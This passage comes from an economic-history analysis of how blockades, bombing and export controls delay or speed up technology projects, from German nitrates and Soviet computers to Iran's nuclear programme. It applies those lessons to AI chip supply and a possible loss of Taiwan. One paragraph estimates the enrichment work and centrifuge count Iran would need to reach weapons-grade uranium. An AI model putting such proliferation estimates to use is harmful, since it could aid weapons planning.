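| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon | One to two years |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |
| President Trump | Decades |

Those who ordered the attack gave the longest estimates, as one would expect, but the estimates also measure different things. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges would take years, while making enough material for one bomb might take less time if Iran kept its stockpile and one small hidden centrifuge hall.

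Iran had little enrichment work left to do. By the standard formula, turning natural uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade material takes roughly 4,800 units of enrichment work, while starting from 42 kilograms at 60% takes about 60. One set of around 170 modern centrifuges could do that in about a month. Shaping the uranium into a working weapon would take longer, and the strikes also killed scientists and destroyed workshops that Iran would have needed to do this.

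The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026, eight months after the first attacks. Repeated attacks should lengthen the delay, as they did at Leuna, but Iran's uranium is harder to find than the Leuna plant was, because a few hundred kilograms fit into containers that a truck can move. Inspectors also lost most of their access after the first attacks, so outside governments have known less about the programme since then. The 2015 nuclear agreement had a more measurable effect. It removed about 98% of Iran's enriched uranium and lengthened the time needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran began expanding the programme again after the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

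### Soviet copies of IBM machines

From 1950, the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including advanced computers. The embargo restricted supplies gradually, with no sudden cutoff.

Soviet engineers at first built their own designs, and some were good. The BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, carried out about a million operations a second. But Soviet factories made many models that could not run one another's programs, and software was scarce. In December 1967 the government decided to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The Soviet Union's allies joined the project in 1969, and the first models appeared around 1972. A second series, based on IBM's 1970 machines, followed in the late 1970s.

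The bloc was therefore seven or eight years behind each time. If computers of a given price double in power every two years, a seven-year lag means machines about eleven times weaker. Copying solved a real problem by giving the bloc access to a huge library of Western programs. But it also gave up the chance of getting ahead, because the bloc could not start copying a machine until the original existed, and money and engineers moved from original designs to reproducing decisions that IBM had made years earlier.

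It is hard to tell how far the embargo caused this. It made it impossible to buy IBM machines in bulk, which made copying them more attractive. But central planning would have hurt the industry anyway, because it rewarded factories for the number of machines they shipped and gave them little reason to make the machines work well. The embargo was also loose. The West licensed some large computers for civilian use in the 1970s, and Soviet agents bought others through front companies. These channels could not supply manufacturing skill, because engineers who can copy a circuit from a single stolen example still can't learn from it how to make a million of them reliably.

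The Soviet case clearly resembles that of Chinese developers who train models on the answers of American ones, though the Chinese lag is months, not years. The Soviet case suggests that a follower can stay a steady distance behind for decades while losing the ability to lead. It also suggests that the embargo's strongest effect may have been on what Soviet engineers chose to work on, which can't be measured by counting blocked shipments.

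### When denial delays a project and when it speeds one up

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. People remember the blockade that created an industry and the raid that crippled one, but forget the many shortages that only caused delays. Attackers also choose targets they expect to be vulnerable. Any pattern across these seven cases is only suggestive.

| Case | Substitute when supplies stopped | Time to replace what was lost | Result |
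|---|---|---|---|
| German nitrates | A new process with one factory | 5 months to 2½ years | Shortage, then a much larger industry |
| American rubber | Known chemistry, almost no plants | About 2 years | Severe shortage, then a surplus |
| German heavy water | Graphite, wrongly rejected | Never | No working reactor |
| German synthetic fuel | None | Days or weeks, until the next raid | Collapse |
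| Iraq's reactor | Uranium enrichment | Unfinished after 10 years | Slower route, larger effort |
| Iran's centrifuges, 2009–10 | Spare machines | About a year | Short delay, then expansion |
| Soviet computers | Copies | 7 or 8 years per generation | Lasting lag |

The projects that recovered during a war used substitutes that someone had already made work. Germany had a functioning ammonia factory in 1914, and the American alcohol plants used a method that others had proved. Untested processes arrived late even with unlimited money. Projects also needed a safe place to build. Japan could not bomb Louisiana, and Leuna was beyond the range of French aircraft in 1917, though Allied bombers could reach it by 1944.

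An attack or cutoff sped up a project only if the government had also been putting much less effort into it than it could. Iraq's leaders had barely tried before 1981, and Washington had refused to pay for synthetic rubber, so a shock could persuade them to do more. Germany was already putting all the effort it could into fuel production, so bombing could not increase that effort.

Even then, the enemy's action usually sped up only the development of a substitute. Synthetic ammonia and synthetic rubber arrived years sooner because of the blockades, and the whole world used them afterwards. But neither Germany nor the United States had more nitrogen or rubber during the first years of the shortage than it would have had in peace. Iraq is the only case here in which the attack may have hastened the outcome the attacker feared.

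Huawei's position resembles Oppau's in 1914 in some ways. It has a working process but makes under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, and Oppau's nitrogen output was about the same fraction of Germany's imports from Chile. Oppau's owners then expanded output at least seventeenfold in four years because Germany had its own coal, steel and engineers, whereas Huawei's suppliers still depend on foreign machines and scarce memory. American developers would face a harder problem if they lost Taiwan. A new fab takes about as long to build as guayule takes to grow, and AI companies already spend nearly all they can raise. The neglected resource is the government's own effort, so any acceleration would have to come from the government.

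## Statistical studies of blockades, shortages and wartime production

Economists study blockades and shortages by comparing many regions, industries or factories that the same war affected to different degrees. They usually take the change in the places the war hit hard and subtract the change in other places over the same years. If output rose by 50% where a blockade was tight and by 20% where it was loose, they attribute the 30-point difference to the blockade. Anything that affected every place equally cancels out, which removes many rival explanations but also means that most of these studies can't show whether a country as a whole gained or lost.

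### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, an early spinning machine, and Britain had about 18,000. The French had blueprints and industrial spies, and had hired some British engineers. But Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, and French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much as British. In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods. He wanted to weaken Britain, not to help French cotton spinners, and he later offered a prize of a million francs for a machine to spin flax instead.

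Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the unevenness of this blockade as a natural experiment. Smugglers could easily reach southern France through Gibraltar, Malta and Spain, but northern France became much harder to reach. Counting each kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land, the cheapest route from London to the average French department (an administrative district) lengthened from 379 kilometres to 1,055. Across the 88 departments studied, total spinning capacity nearly quadrupled between 1803 and 1812, from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. Most of the growth was in the north, while mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of increase in distance from London added about as many spindles per head as the average department had in 1812. Wool and leather, which had traded less with Britain, showed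 no such pattern.

The protected regions roughly kept their head start without extending it. Each extra spindle that a department owed to the blockade in 1812 meant two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887, while French spinning as a whole grew about threefold and then fivefold over the same periods. The protected regions also had higher industrial output per head than other regions in 1860, but no longer did by 1896.

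These long-run estimates are less secure than the short-run ones, because the change in distance only weakly predicts a department's 1812 capacity. Tariffs also protected French mills after 1815, so their survival doesn't prove that they could compete. Exports are better evidence that they could. France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, but by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, objects that French spinning still looked backward compared with Britain's, judging by the number of spindles per worker.

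Huawei is the obvious modern parallel, since American controls shield it from Nvidia in its home market. The French case suggests that such protection can create an industry that survives, though not necessarily one that catches up. But mechanized spinning was much easier to start than chipmaking. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French machines of the period probably ran by hand. Juhász told Smith (2018), in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, that the argument for protection really works only for countries behind the technological frontier. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect American AI developers to benefit from losing Taiwan's chips.

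### Invention that follows scarcity

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports that had supplied 77% of Britain's cotton. India, which had supplied 17%, was the only other large source. Its cotton was dirty and short-fibred, with small seeds that clung to the plant, and the machines built for American cotton tended to damage it. British textile output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

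In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) sorted British patents for preparing and spinning cotton into 22 types of machinery. Three types dealt with the main difficulties of Indian cotton: removing seeds, loosening and cleaning the fibres, and combing out dirt. These three accounted for 4% to 6% of the patents before the American Civil War. Their share rose above 15% during the war and was back to 6% by 1867. Patents in these types roughly tripled during the war relative to the other 19. The manufacturer Dobson & Barlow, which had sold no cotton gins (the machines that remove seeds) before the war, then went through four designs in four years.

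Only three types of machinery were affected, so chance is hard to rule out. The result barely passes Hanlon's most conservative statistical test, and the same result for high-quality patents, those whose owners paid to renew them, fails it.

Economists call this pattern directed technical change, because a change in the supply of an input steers what people invent. Two forces pull in opposite directions. A plentiful input offers a bigger market to anyone who designs machines for it. A scarce input makes the goods produced from it more expensive, so machines that use it well become more valuable. Which force wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same measure that economists apply to labour and compute. In the model that Hanlon uses, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the long-run results are

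relative technology ∝ (relative supply)^(σ−1)

relative price ∝ (relative supply)^(σ−2).

In the model, inventors work on the input that has become more plentiful when σ is above 1, and on the scarce one when it is below 1. When σ is above 2, new technology makes the plentiful input so useful that its relative price ends up higher than before. Estimates of σ for Indian and American cotton run from 1.96 to more than 5.5, and none are reliable. But Indian cotton behaved as the model predicts for a high σ. Its price relative to American cotton fell at first, then recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American, but they were too minor to interest inventors, and their relative prices stayed low.

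An AI developer cut off from the best chips would have to choose between making better use of substitutes and getting more out of the few good chips it has left. Chinese engineers have done some of the first by working around the slow links on Nvidia's H800. One of the estimates described earlier puts σ near zero, which means that labour and compute are very hard to substitute for each other. If that estimate is right, most of the effort should go into saving compute.

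The theory predicts the direction of invention better than its value. By Hanlon's estimate, British mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–68. A pound of it yielded only 5% to 8% more yarn after patents tripled. This gain excludes any savings in labour, but it is small compared with a fall in output of up to half. The return of imports after the war ended the shortage. Inventors could design a better gin without large amounts of cotton, an advantage AI researchers would lack because they need compute to test methods of saving it.

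### Confiscated patents

War also lets a country take its enemy's knowledge. The United States confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents, most of them German, during the First World War, and from 1919 a foundation acting for the government licensed 727 of them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Moser and Voena divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. Patenting by American inventors rose by 20% to 25% more in those fields than in the others.

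The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, reaching nearly 60% in the 1930s. The delay probably occurred because patents left out details needed to make the products. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent. BASF had withheld critical details of its ammonia process from its patent application, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. At the chemical company Du Pont, a licence held by the company itself increased its later patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another firm, which suggests that chemists learned mainly by making the product.

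American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked this by looking at all the patents firms could have licensed, and got similar results. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no increase in patenting.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany rose by 28% in the fields where the United States had licensed out confiscated German patents, so confiscation did not discourage German inventors. They cite historical evidence that the demands of war had weakened these fields, which would make 28% an underestimate.

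A captured chip design or a list of settings from one of TSMC's machines would have the same limits as a German patent, but a stolen AI model would work as soon as someone loaded its files onto suitable chips. The thief would need the missing know-how only to build a better model.

### Recent work on embargoes

The best recent evidence from outside the chip controls comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of ordinary goods with military uses. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported similar goods the rule did not cover. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49%, their patenting by 41% and their number of active inventors by 30%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications for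 those products. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, warn that export controls can spur the breakthroughs they are meant to stop.

"Breakthroughs" overstates what these figures show, since they measure research effort and subsidised patents, not whether any firm matched the American product it could no longer buy. Still, the comparison between goods just inside and just outside the rule is good, and makes it hard to argue that embargoes merely suppress research.

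Isolation from other researchers seems to have different effects from a shortage of parts. Ongena, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sanctions and Knowledge Spillovers*, found that Russian patent applications take longer to get through the patent offices of countries that sanction Russia, and that later inventors cite Russian patents less. These findings measure how foreigners treat Russian inventions more than how much Russians invent. But among Chinese firms that Washington has blacklisted, those that used to work with American inventors have filed fewer patents since. So far the chip controls have mostly limited Chinese AI developers' access to hardware, and the developers could still read American papers and study American models. A war would probably cut off much of that access too.

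### Research money that outlasted the war

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded work on radar, medicines and, at first, the atomic bomb. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced every invention it funded. They found that the funding created local clusters of particular technologies, with more start-ups and high-tech jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper, Gross and Sampat (2020) reported that it also permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies the office had funded.

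The main difficulty is that the office gave contracts to laboratories that were already good, some of which would have grown anyway, and Cold War military spending later favoured many of the same places. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalising from that war. If the pattern holds for AI, a wartime government that decided which laboratories got chips could influence who leads the field, and with which methods, for decades, though it would not necessarily get advanced AI any sooner.

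### Did the war make factories more productive?

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), Field reports that total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell in manufacturing as a whole. Many histories of the American war effort hold instead that factories became more productive as workers gained practice with mass production. The last column below compounds the yearly rates.

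| Period | Change per year | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | −3.7% | −11% |
| 1941–45 | −5.1% | −19% |
| 1941–48 | −1.4% | −9% |

By these figures, the fall between 1944 and 1945 alone was about 9%, when the war was ending and many factories had to change products a second time. Field's main explanation is this switching, which moved manufacturers from goods they knew well to goods they had hardly made before.

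Shortages lowered productivity further. According to Field, the synthetic rubber that replaced lost imports took up to a third more labour to mill than natural rubber. From January to August 1944 the industry had too few mills to process all the available rubber, and early in 1945 a shortage of carbon black, a filler, cut its working week from seven days to six. When a factory stops for lack of parts, it still has all its machines, so its output per unit of capital falls. In a passage quoted by the history website Bunk, Field notes that firms also hoarded scarce materials, which left other plants idle.

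Wartime productivity figures are unreliable because it is hard to value military goods, such as tanks, against civilian goods, such as cars. Field therefore puts most weight on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, both years of peace for American factories. He acknowledges in *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War* that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. The figures also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show what productivity would have been without the war.

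*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) finds that aircraft plants became more productive when demand for their aircraft rose. The study follows individual production lines. Because the armed forces may have favored good factories, it relies on changes in military strategy, which raised demand for some types of aircraft and not others. In Ilzetzki's 2021 slides, the estimated effect is a 0.2% rise in productivity for each 1% rise in demand, so a plant whose orders doubled would become about 15% more productive. Plants with idle capacity mostly just used it. The gains came in plants that were already near their limits, which improved their methods, reduced absenteeism and sent more work to outside suppliers.

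Both findings can be true. Ilzetzki compared aircraft plants with one another, which can't reveal a loss they all shared, whereas Field's figures include car factories that were learning to build tanks. For example, if a tenth of manufacturing consists of aircraft plants that become 15% more productive, half switches to unfamiliar goods and becomes 30% less productive, and the rest stays the same, productivity across the sector falls by 13.5%. Some of the aircraft plants' gains may even have reduced other factories' productivity, since the military's favoured programmes got scarce materials first.

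The pressure in Ilzetzki's study also came from too many orders rather than missing supplies. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its chips kept running but it could not buy more, and would probably find ways to use them better. A developer that had to move its work to unfamiliar chips would be closer to the converted car factory. DeepSeek, for example, tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's hardware. After the loss of Taiwan, American developers would face the first problem immediately and the second when replacement chips from Samsung or Intel began to arrive.

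### Slow responses and poor substitutes

The quickest response in any of these studies came from British machine makers, who were modifying existing carding machines within the first year of the cotton shortage. Patents for new kinds of cotton gin peaked two to three years after the blockade began. Confiscated German patents took most of a decade to have their full effect. DeepSeek published its workaround for the H800's slow links 26 months after the first US chip rules, about as long as gin patents took to peak.

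AI time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, so these delays are long by comparison. Even a response as fast as the carding machines would come too late to affect a race that one side wins in six months. If advanced AI is ten years away, the French mills and the wartime research clusters are much more relevant, because both changed who was strong in an industry long after the war that created them.

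British mills could also switch to Indian cotton, which rose from 7% of the cotton they used in 1860 to 59% in 1862, because India already grew large amounts of it and ships could still carry it. No equivalent supply of AI chips exists outside Taiwan. If Taiwan's supply were cut off, better methods could only get more out of the remaining chips until new fabs and packaging plants opened.
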